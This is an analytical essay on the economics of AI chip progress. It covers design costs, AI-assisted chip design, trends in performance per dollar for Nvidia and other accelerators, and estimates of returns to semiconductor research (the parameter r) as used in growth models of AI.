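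Citing rising design costs as a separate reason to lower an estimate of research productivity counts the same money twice if the estimate already includes design spending. Suppose chips improve by 30 percent in each of two years, but research spending rises from $10 billion in the first to $15 billion in the second, and design accounts for $4 billion of the increase. Research productivity has fallen by a third, from 3 percent per billion dollars to 2 percent. That fall already includes the extra $4 billion spent on design.

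Design costs can also enter the calculation through prices. A company recovers them from its customers, so higher design costs may reduce measured performance per dollar while also increasing measured research effort. The design cost per chip is small for a high-volume AI chip, but for a chip that sells 100,000 units it could be larger than the manufacturing cost.

Design budgets include some work that isn't research in the ordinary sense, such as adapting an old circuit to a new node, which teaches engineers little, or writing software for particular customers. A growth model should still count this work if a better chip can't be sold without it, because the relevant input is the total effort needed for an improvement. It should leave out spending on features that don't affect performance per dollar.

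A large fixed cost is also different from a low return on further spending. Suppose producing any chip at the newest node once cost a company $50 million and now costs $500 million. In both periods, each further $50 million spent on architecture makes the chip 10 percent faster. The company used to get its first 10 percent for a total of $100 million and now pays $550 million, so its average return is much worse, but its return on the next $50 million is unchanged. It can now double its improvement by raising its budget from $550 million to $600 million, an increase of only 9 percent.

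Rising fixed costs alone give no reason to think that λ, the response of progress to extra spending in the *GATE* equation, has fallen. They are better evidence for a positive φ, since the minimum budget has risen as chips have improved. Showing that returns also worsened after 2005 would require evidence that design effort began to grow faster relative to the improvements it produced. The IBS series can't provide this evidence because it starts at 28 nm and doesn't measure how much chips improved.

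High fixed costs could still slow progress by leaving fewer companies able to try new ideas. Among rich companies, however, more seem to be designing chips. Asia Times lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu as AI developers that turned to designing their own chips within a few weeks of one another.

### What AI tools have saved so far

The clearest measured saving comes from Nvidia, which has to redraw its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard logic cells each time it moves to a new manufacturing process. This used to take eight engineers about ten months. An AI system called NB-Cell now does it overnight on one GPU, as Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. He also described AI-designed circuits that were 20 to 30 percent better than human designs.

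The saving is large for that task but small for the whole project. At an assumed $300,000 per engineer per year, eighty engineer-months cost $2 million, or 0.3 percent of IBS's estimate for a 2 nm chip. The time saved may matter more if other work has to wait for the library. Dally added that Nvidia is still a long way from having AI design a chip without human input, and that verification remains one of the longest stages.

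OpenAI has the most impressive result on a complete commercial chip. In June 2026 it announced that it and Broadcom had taken Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly by using OpenAI's own models (OpenAI, 2026). A leading-edge chip normally takes 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). OpenAI also credited Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its software and hardware teams. It did not say how much money was saved. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI.

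OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had earlier said that its models achieved "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025). Smaller components make every chip cheaper to manufacture, so such reductions could eventually save more money than lower design costs would.

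AI agents can already take small chip designs from an idea to a finished layout. Krishna and colleagues work at Verkor, which develops one such agent. In 12 hours, the agent turned a 219-word brief into a complete layout for a simple processor about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Two months later, the team reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) that a new version had spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for language models, starting from a research paper and a page of instructions. The agent wrote its own specification, found and fixed a design error, and laid out the circuit for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

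The accelerator would cover about 5.7 mm² in a 16 nm process, less than 1% of the area of a large AI die. The agent tested it only on short passages of text because it had too few simulation servers. Verkor found that human review was the main bottleneck. The company expects teams using its system to finish the most complex chips in three to six months, but has not yet shown this. In October, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) described a similar division of labour. Agents wrote, optimised and verified a processor and ran it on an FPGA board, while a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop.

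Commercial AI tools for chip design are spreading quickly. Downing (2026) reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that all three main suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, now offer AI agents, though they mean different things by "autonomous". Synopsys plans to make its seven agents generally available by the end of the year. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of the engineers surveyed reported using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9 percent described it as broadly integrated into their work.

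In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), many engineers use AI but few first versions of chips succeed. This is weak evidence that the tools don't work, because many of the chips must have been in development before the current agents existed, and the survey also counts older machine-learning methods as AI. It does show that AI had not yet made verification easy. The study doesn't identify a single cause for the fall in first-version success but suggests that chips now combine more processors, software and security requirements than before.

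### How far AI could reverse the trend

If AI halved the cost of software and verification, IBS's estimate of the design cost of a 2 nm chip would fall from $725 million to $491 million, which is still between the 5 nm and 3 nm figures in the Marvell series.

If AI cut everything except masks by 90 percent, and masks accounted for $35 million of the budget, the 2 nm design would cost about $104 million, still more than twice the 28 nm figure. The same tools would cut the cost of a 28 nm design to about $5 million, so the newer node would remain about 20 times as expensive to design for. But the gap would shrink from about $680 million to $100 million, and many more products could sell enough chips to justify the newer node. Masks would then make up a third of the 2 nm budget, and design software can do little to lower their price.

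Companies may spend the savings on more design work. Verkor expects a team that now works on one chip to explore many designs at once. Total spending could then stay the same while chips improve faster.

In a growth model, this would count as an increase in research effort, because an AI agent that does an engineer's work adds to the input. A modeller who adds AI labour to research effort and also raises r because AI has made design cheaper would be counting the gain twice, just as a pessimist can count rising design costs twice.

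## What happened to the performance per dollar of AI chips

Between 28 nm and 7 nm, the number of transistors per dollar grew only about 5 percent a year, and after 7 nm it fell. Yet the performance per dollar of AI chips kept doubling about every two years. This is evidence against the second premise of the pessimistic argument, that the breakdowns in scaling slowed the quantity that growth models track. The premise is more plausible if one excludes the gains that designers can't repeat.

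Early estimates of growth in performance per dollar were lower. In 2017 the research group AI Impacts estimated that the performance per dollar of the cheapest computing was growing by 15 to 26 percent a year (tenfold every 10 to 16 years), down from 78 percent (tenfold every four years) over the previous quarter-century. Epoch AI found faster growth in GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI developers use. Its 2022 study of 470 GPU models found growth of 32 percent a year (doubling every 2.5 years), and its 2023 study found 39 percent (doubling every 2.1 years) for GPUs used in machine learning. These studies compared performance in 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers were already giving up for shorter numbers.

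### What a dollar has bought since 2023

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate is a trend fitted to quarterly data on 24 chips, weighted by sales, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars.

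The measure adjusts for shorter numbers by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones. Both come to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. Merely splitting each 16-bit circuit into two 8-bit ones therefore doesn't count as an improvement.

Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The twelve quarters contain only one complete change of generation, so the trend depends heavily on where the series starts and ends. Comparing the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the quarters, which can't show how the trend would have looked if Nvidia had released its chips on a different schedule.

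In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times the launch price of its P100 from 2016 and performs about 200 times as many bit-operations. Epoch AI concludes that it is about 37 times as cost-effective, which is also a gain of 49 percent a year over the nine years. But the adjustment does not remove quite all the benefit of shorter numbers, because the GB300 does three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, not twice as many. Measured on 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is about 130 times as fast as the P100, and the gain per dollar is 42 percent a year.

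Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because they built the chips mainly for their own data centres. Google's TPU v6e therefore looks 2.5 times as cost-effective as a GB300, though an outside buyer would probably have paid much more for it than Google did. This difference in pricing had little effect on the trend up to 2025. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's A100, H100/H200 and Blackwell chips alone grew 46 percent a year between the first and last quarters, slightly faster than that of all chips together.

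The shift towards chips priced near cost could matter more in later data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. If buyers keep moving towards such chips, measured performance per dollar will rise even without any technical progress.

### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

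*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) goes back further, covering 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. The team includes Flamm, whose price index showed a sharp slowdown in Intel's processors. The table shows how many years each quantity took to double, for all 102 chips and for the fastest chip of each year.

| Quantity | All chips | Fastest chip each year |
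|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.67 | – |
| 64-bit operations per second | 2.05–3.79 | 2.0 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29–3.41 | 2.66–2.68 |
| Launch price | 5.03 | 3.39 |
| Power | 15 | 8.45 |

The 16-bit performance of the fastest chips grew 69 percent a year, only a little slower than that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. But launch prices rose 23 percent a year, so performance per dollar grew about 37 percent a year, or roughly 41 percent after inflation. That is within Epoch AI's interval for the years since 2023, so there is no sign in either dataset that progress in AI chips was slowing by 2025.

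The performance per dollar of AI chips has kept up with the slower part of the Dennard scaling era but not the faster part. Under Dennard's rules, each node gave 2.9 times as many switching operations at roughly the same cost per chip. That is a gain of 42 percent a year when nodes came every three years, and 69 percent when they came every two. Gains for AI chips have also been far smaller than in the exceptional years from 1998 to 2001, when Flamm's index of Intel's prices fell 73 percent a year.

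Performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations, improved more slowly. Nvidia gave it a lower priority, and it has fallen since the H100 of 2022. Some of the progress in AI chips therefore came from using chip space that scientists would have wanted for 64-bit arithmetic.

### Dally's account of a thousandfold gain

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, William Dally of Nvidia said that a single Nvidia chip could run AI models about a thousand times faster than one from ten years earlier. He attributed the gain to four sources, whose separate gains multiply to 1,000.

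| Source | Gain | Can designers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | Mostly one-off: few bits are left to remove |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | Mostly one-off: little overhead is left |
| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5× | Yes, but each step is slow and expensive |
| Sparsity | 2× | One-off for a given pattern of zeros |

Shorter numbers save so much because a multiplier circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, much as in long multiplication. Its size therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the area of a 32-bit one. Neural networks usually tolerate the rounding errors that shorter numbers introduce. A whole chip gains less than its multipliers do, because wires and memory shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues note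 that halving the length of the numbers usually doubles speed, and they call it implausible that such reductions could continue.

Chips use less energy per calculation when each instruction does more arithmetic. An ordinary processor must fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers before doing any arithmetic. For a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, Dally estimated that this overhead takes about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units called Tensor Cores. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices with a single instruction, doing 64 multiply-and-adds per clock cycle. Sharing the overhead across that much arithmetic reduces it to about a fifth of the energy spent on arithmetic, so eliminating the rest would save less than 20 percent of the total energy.

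Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips have supported it since 2020, for networks in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. This doubles the peak speed, but a developer benefits only if the network still works with half its values set to zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave sparsity out of their trends for the fastest chips.

Nvidia's specifications confirm the total. The K20X of 2012 did 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and the H100 of 2022 does almost 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. It is less clear how much each source contributed. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X, so the factor of 2.5 for manufacturing can't be the increase in transistors. Dally was probably describing how much more work the same circuit could do for the same energy. The H100's ordinary cores, which don't use matrix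 instructions, do 17 times as many 32-bit operations per second as the K20X, partly because the chip uses about three times as much power.

His figures therefore show that design contributed more than manufacturing, but designers still needed smaller transistors to make room for the matrix units. At 28 nm, an H100 or a Blackwell chip would be far too large to print as one die.

Dally was also describing performance per chip, which companies can raise by making chips bigger. Nvidia's dies had nearly reached the maximum printable size by the H100, so for Blackwell it joined two large dies that work as one chip. Nvidia could join more dies in future, but each one adds to the cost, so this raises performance per dollar much less than performance per chip. The same is true of running chips at higher power, which rose from 171 watts in the leading chip of 2007 to 1,100 watts in that of 2025. The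 owner has to pay for the extra electricity and cooling, but a measure based on chip prices leaves these costs out.

### How much came from cheaper transistors

Performance per dollar can be split into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{performance}}{\text{dollar}} = \frac{\text{transistors}}{\text{dollar}} \times \frac{\text{performance}}{\text{transistor}}$$

The next table uses Nvidia's specifications to calculate the second part. Performance is in bit-operations, without sparsity, as in Epoch AI's measure.

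| Chip | Transistors (billion) | Peak bit-operations per second (trillion) | Bit-operations per second per transistor (thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 7.1 | 126 | 18 |
| P100 (2016) | 15.3 | 299 | 20 |
| V100 (2017) | 21.1 | 2,000 | 95 |
| A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 4,990 | 92 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 15,800 | 198 |
| GB200 (2024) | 208 | 40,000 | 192 |
| GB300 (2025) | 208 | 60,000 | 288 |

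From the P100 to the GB300, the number of transistors rose 13.6-fold and the price 5.5-fold, so a dollar bought about 2.5 times as many transistors. Performance per transistor rose about 15-fold, which accounts for most of the 37-fold gain in performance per dollar.

That improvement came in steps. Performance per transistor hardly changed between 2012 and 2016, which fits the slow trend AI Impacts reported in 2017. Matrix units then raised it almost fivefold within a year. It doubled with the H100, which had larger matrix units and a higher clock speed. The increase in the GB300 came entirely from faster 4-bit arithmetic.

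Without the jump to matrix units, performance per dollar would have risen about 7.6-fold over the nine years, or 25 percent a year. Without the faster 4-bit arithmetic either, it would have risen fivefold, or 20 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and matrix units together brought roughly a tenfold gain. Spreading that gain over their 18 years and removing it lowers the growth in performance per dollar for their fastest chips from about 41 to 24 percent a year. Both results fall in the range that AI Impacts measured before matrix units arrived.

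Removing these gains may understate future progress. Every long run of technical progress includes some improvements that nobody can make twice, and lowering the voltage under Dennard's rules turned out to be one of them. A forecaster who excluded all such improvements would always predict stagnation. In 2017, a forecaster extrapolating from GPU prices would have missed the matrix units that appeared that year. The 20 percent is better read as a rough estimate of how fast performance per dollar would improve if designers found no replacement for matrix units and shorter numbers than as the underlying trend.

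### Transistors make up little of the price

The GB200 has no more performance per transistor than the H100, and TSMC makes both with versions of its 5 nm process. Yet in Epoch AI's figures, the GB200 delivers 76 percent more performance per dollar than an H100 at its 2025 price, because Nvidia charged much less per transistor. An H100 at $26,000 cost about $325 per billion transistors, while a GB200 at its implied price of about $37,000 cost about $180.

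A billion 5 nm transistors from TSMC cost about $3.14 at the reported wafer prices, or $5.40 in Bajarin's model of large AI chips. A Blackwell chip's 208 billion transistors therefore cost Nvidia roughly $650 to $1,100. That is 10 to 18 percent of the $6,400 that Epoch AI estimates it costs to produce a B200, which contains the same GPU, and 2 to 3 percent of what a customer pays. If TSMC doubled its wafer prices and Nvidia passed on the extra cost, the price of an AI chip would rise by only about 2 or 3 percent.

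A stall in cost per transistor has little direct effect on the price of a leading AI chip. The limits on power and density matter more, because Nvidia could easily afford more transistors if it could fit them into a chip and cool them.

Most of the remaining production cost goes on memory, packaging and testing. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of DRAM dies beside the processor. The package connects these stacks to the logic dies through thousands of very short wires, and a fault in assembly can ruin all the expensive parts. Memory has grown from 16 gigabytes on a P100 to 288 on a GB300. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory size per dollar on the fastest chip of each year rose only 5.8 percent a year, and bandwidth per dollar 5.6 percent, before adjusting for inflation.

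Memory is also scarce. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware. Suppose memory accounts for $3,000 of a chip's $6,400 production cost. If the price of memory rises by half, the chip costs 23 percent more to make, even if the cost per logic transistor stays the same.

Nvidia's profit is much larger than any of these costs. A B200 that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000 has a gross margin of 79 to 84 percent. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin rose from 59 percent in its 2017 financial year to 75 percent in 2025, so production costs fell from 41 to 25 percent of revenue. If margins on AI chips rose by the same amount, the increase slowed the growth of performance per dollar by about 8 percentage points a year over nine years. This estimate is rough because Nvidia earned most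 of its revenue from gaming chips in 2017.

Much of the jump in performance per dollar after mid-2024 may have come from Nvidia accepting a smaller margin on each chip, although that margin was still very high. The investment bank Raymond James estimated that an H100 cost about $3,300 to make. If that is right, production cost nearly doubled from the H100 to the B200 while peak performance rose about 2.5-fold, so performance per dollar of production cost improved by only about 30 percent. At the prices customers paid, it improved by 76 percent.

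Pricing can greatly affect how rival chips from the same year compare in performance per dollar. In a November benchmark described in EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026), Amazon's Trainium3 was only 4 percent faster than Nvidia's GB300 system but delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar. Since their speeds were so close, most of that difference must have come from cost. Nvidia's system started answering sooner, so some customers may still prefer it.

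Market prices are the right input for a growth model that predicts how much computing people can afford. But they are a poor measure of how productive chip research has been, because Nvidia can change its prices by far more than a new generation of manufacturing technology changes its costs.

### Whether peak operations overstate progress

All of these trends use peak speeds from specification sheets. Well-tuned AI workloads typically achieve 35 to 50 percent of those speeds, and poorly tuned ones much less. If these percentages stayed constant, growth rates wouldn't be affected, but if they fell, peak speeds would overstate progress.

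The slow growth of memory bandwidth is a reason to expect the gap to widen. To produce each token, or piece of a word, a chip running a language model has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each request, or one operation per byte. A P100 can do about 26 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and an H100 can do about 295. An H100 would therefore have to serve about 300 requests at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, even ignoring everything else it has to read. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per unit of memory bandwidth grew 30 percent a year on the fastest chips.

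This problem affects training less, because training processes large batches of text with the same weights. It matters most for inference (running a trained model), especially for AI agents, which work through long tasks and have to keep a lot of text in memory.

For inference, however, Epoch AI's recent work suggests that peak speeds have understated progress. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their arithmetic speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, by this measure, a GB300 provides about 25 times as much capacity for running agents as an H100, but only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100, so the gain per dollar spent on chips is about 15-fold. Those prices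 exclude the rack and the links between chips.

Extra memory can have a disproportionate effect because the weights take up a fixed amount. If a chip's share of the weights takes up 60 gigabytes, an H100 with 80 gigabytes has 20 left for the text of current requests, while a GB300 with 288 has 228 left, about 11 times as much. The GB300 can therefore serve many more requests each time it reads the weights. Links between chips also help because they let a company spread a large model over many chips and pool their memory. Nexithon Technologies puts the gain from connecting GPUs in groups of 72 instead of eight at about 1.9 times per GPU.

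Benchmarks also show very large gains. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 was 20 times as fast as the previous generation at running agents. But Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, warns that the older H200 may have more room for improvement, because Artificial Analysis staff set that system up themselves, while vendors tuned some of the others.

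Tuning can make the same chip many times faster. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), by the investment firm Wing, three software changes made AMD's MI355X 19 times as fast on one model between February and May 2026. Wing also cites measurements by SemiAnalysis in which the B200 chip was 4.4 times as fast in a 72-GPU rack as in an eight-GPU server. A model that attributed all of this improvement to chip research would count software progress as hardware progress, and might count it again in its estimate of software research.

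Li estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the effect of companies buying more chips, so the ratio between them is more useful. It implies that each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The ratio comes from a model of typical agent workloads, and it covers a period when buyers were replacing older chips with ones that had much more memory and were linked in much larger groups.

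A modeller estimating how many AI workers a dollar can support should prefer an inference measure to peak operations, but be wary of projecting that 1.8-fold gain over many years. Nvidia can enlarge the groups again, but another ninefold increase would put 648 GPUs in each, and the cables, switches and cooling would make up a larger share of the cost.

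## How much research each improvement takes

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that slower growth in research effort does not explain the slowdown. If it does, progress should pick up again when people or AI systems do more research. Testing the premise requires measuring both how much research the industry did and how much chips improved.

### Counting the researchers behind Moore's law

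In the best-known measurement, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of researchers from company accounts. According to a 2017 version of the study, they added up the R&D budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. Then they divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the industry's budget could have hired. Dividing by pay keeps a general rise in salaries from being counted as extra research. Many of the companies also made other products, such as televisions, so they used each company's patents to estimate how much of its research concerned semiconductors.

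"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a processor doubled every two years throughout the period it studies, rather than measuring the improvement in chips year by year. It describes this as constant growth of 35 percent a year. That is a continuous growth rate (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by two years), equivalent to a rise of 41 percent from one year to the next. Economists use continuous rates here because they can divide one by another without distortion.

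Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the assumed rate of improvement stayed the same. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year, and halved about every ten years.

The study assumes constant growth, so the research productivity it calculates falls exactly as fast as research effort rises. It therefore can't show whether productivity began falling faster when Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Any real slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall steeper, as the study notes, but it doesn't estimate by how much. The result is still good evidence that each improvement since the 1970s has needed more effort than the last.

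A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues put the rise in effort at 78-fold and the fall in research productivity at 10.1 percent a year. The difference seems to be mainly because the draft left out large, diversified companies such as IBM, RCA and Toshiba. These companies did much of the early chip research, but Bloom and colleagues had not yet worked out how to separate it from the companies' other research. Leaving them out made the starting level of effort much too low. Intel, then a young company, made up 2.7 percent of the 1971 total in the draft and only 0.4 percent in the version published that September.

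### From research effort to r

The research equation in *GATE*, without its factor for physical limits, is the standard one in this field:

$$\frac{1}{H}\frac{dH}{dt} = \theta \, H^{-\phi} \, I^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\phi}$$

The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues still start from it to model AI progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). H can be any measure of how good a technology is, such as performance per dollar, and I is the research effort in a given year.

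The meaning of r is easiest to see when λ is 1, so that twice the effort in a year brings twice the progress. Multiplying both sides of the equation by H<sup>φ</sup> and adding up over time gives

$$H^{\phi} = \phi \, \theta \, C, \qquad \text{so } H \text{ is proportional to } C^{r}$$

where C is all the research done so far, assuming that H was negligible when research began. Each time C doubles, H doubles r times. Conversely, to double H once, the industry has to multiply C by 2<sup>1/r</sup>. The research needed for one doubling is the difference between two successive values of C, so it also grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup> each time, as Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* notes.

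If r is 7.1, each doubling takes about 10 percent more research than the one before. If r is 4.3 it takes 17 percent more, and if r is 1 it takes twice as much. The eleventh doubling therefore takes 2.7 times as much research as the first when r is 7.1, 5 times as much when r is 4.3, and 1,024 times as much when r is 1.

If research effort and performance both grow at steady rates, a quick way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this method naive and consider it suitable only for rough estimates, but nearly all published values of r for chips come from it.

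The Moore's law study implies surprisingly high returns to chip research. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.17 doublings, so r, the number of transistor-count doublings per doubling of research effort, was about 5.2. Each doubling of the transistor count took about 14 percent more research than the last, which compounds to an 18-fold rise over 21.5 doublings.

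Bloom and colleagues estimate the exponent φ at 0.2 for chips, which indicates the least diminishing returns of all the cases for which they report a figure. For the US economy as a whole, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* quotes their estimate of r as about 0.32, which means that each doubling takes nearly nine times as much research as the last. Research productivity nevertheless fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, because the chip industry expanded its research so quickly and worked through its easier improvements sooner. The 18-fold figure therefore doesn't prove that returns to chip research diminish steeply.

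The value of r depends on which budgets count as research effort. The next table gives r for the study's alternative measures of effort, calculated by the same method.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied r | Extra research per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: budgets scaled by share of semiconductor patents | 8× | 7.2 | 10% |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates | 11× | 6.2 | 12% |
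| Baseline | 18× | 5.2 | 14% |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26× | 4.6 | 16% |
| Baseline of the January 2017 draft | 78× | 3.4 | 22% |
| Intel only | 347× | 2.5 | 31% |

The figure for Intel is extreme because the company was new in 1971 and relied on knowledge that others had paid for, so its own budget is a poor measure of the research behind its chips. The narrow measure may instead understate the growth in research, because it counts only patents in a category for semiconductor devices and how to make them. That category's share of Intel's patents fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010, but much of the company's other work could still have made processors better.

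If λ is 0.75, meaning that some research duplicates other research done at the same time, the estimated fall in productivity is 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8. This doesn't change r, because the estimate of φ shrinks in the same proportion as λ.

### Objections to the Moore's law study

The blog Nintil reanalysed the study's data and found that Intel dominated the spending. Intel raised its R&D budget 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD raised its own 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's processors became six times as fast on one common benchmark and Intel's 1.5 times as fast. Perhaps the data reflect one very large company getting worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas getting harder to find.

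This comparison makes AMD look better than it should, because AMD started far behind and TSMC developed its manufacturing technology. Nintil also tried leaving out chip designers and counting only TSMC and the equipment makers. Their research effort still rose eightfold between 1995 and 2015, whether Nintil adjusted the budgets for graduate pay or for consumer prices. Nintil concluded that no plausible choice of companies would make research productivity constant. An eightfold rise in 20 years is 10.5 percent a year, faster than in the study's baseline, but some of that growth came from TSMC taking over work that other chipmakers used to do themselves.

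Another objection is to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. On the study's assumption, a processor in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. The latest doubling therefore added more than a million times as many transistors as the first, and achieving that with 18 times the effort could be seen as a great success. The economists partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

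For a model of AI growth, however, percentages are the right measure, because doubling performance per dollar doubles the number of AI workers that a given budget can run, no matter how good the chips were before. The feedback loop therefore depends on how much research the next doubling takes.

A more recent challenge uses patents to measure ideas. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of R&D rose, which suggests that researchers still have plenty of ideas. This result is hard to apply to chips. Erdil and colleagues warn that patent counts change when patent law does, and a company can patent many ideas that do little for performance per dollar.

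### Returns before and after 2008

Checking whether returns got worse requires separate estimates for earlier and later years. Davidson made them in 2023 for the *Takeoff speeds report*, using performance per dollar instead of transistor counts. He took research spending from the narrow series in the Moore's law study, which includes equipment makers, then adjusted it for inflation and extended it beyond 2015. He divided the growth of performance per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending. All the growth rates in his table are continuous, and the last two columns are calculated from his figures.

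| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of performance per dollar | r | Doubling time of performance per dollar | Extra research per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 | 1.3 years | 11% |
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 | 1.1 years | 10% |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 | 3.0 years | 17% |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs) | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 | 2.5 years | 14% |

Progress after 2008 was 2.65 times slower than before. Cumulative research grew 1.57 times more slowly, and r was 1.69 times lower. These two factors multiply to 2.65, so taking logarithms turns them into shares that add up:

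$$\underbrace{\ln 2.65}_{0.98} = \underbrace{\ln 1.57}_{0.45} + \underbrace{\ln 1.69}_{0.52}$$

The small discrepancy comes from rounding. Slower growth of research explains 47 percent of the slowdown, and lower returns explain 53 percent. If cumulative research had kept growing at 8.5 percent a year, performance per dollar would have doubled every 1.9 years after 2008 instead of every three years, even at the lower value of r.

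For GPUs, the chips that matter most for AI, the slowdown relative to 1970–2008 was smaller, and slower research growth explains 58 percent of it. Davidson chose the GPU figure of 5.2 as his best estimate of current returns, and *GATE* later adopted it.

The third premise is about half right on these figures. Returns do seem to have gotten worse, but the extra research that each doubling takes rose from 10 to 17 percent, which is a modest change and much smaller than the slowdown in progress might suggest.

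### How firm the fall in r is

Davidson compares progress before and after 2008 using three values for performance per dollar, from 1970, 2008 and 2018. Both periods depend on the 2008 value, so if it is too high, the comparison overstates progress before 2008 and understates progress afterwards.

If the true value for 2008 were half of what Davidson used, growth before 2008 would barely change, because the error is spread over 38 years, but growth afterwards would rise from 23 to 30 percent a year. The later r would rise from 4.3 to 5.5, which would halve the fall in r. If the true value were about a quarter of his figure, the fall would disappear. If it were twice his figure, the later r would drop to about 3, and the fall would be larger. A factor of two is not a large error, because chips on sale in the same year can differ that much in performance per dollar. The GPU estimate is more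 reliable because it comes from hundreds of chips, but there is no comparable estimate from before 2006.

The dates are also not ideal, because the early period includes the first years after Dennard scaling ended and the later one begins well before 28 nm chips went on sale. The rise in chips' power use before 2005 inflates the early value of r.

Davidson measured cumulative research, whose growth rate changes slowly. Growth in yearly spending slowed more, from about 10 percent a year at first to about 4 percent after 2000. Dividing by the growth of yearly spending would therefore attribute more of the slowdown to budgets and less to falling returns. The two methods would agree only if spending had grown at a steady rate for a long time. Cumulative research is the better choice if the research equation is right, because the derivation above leads to C rather than I.

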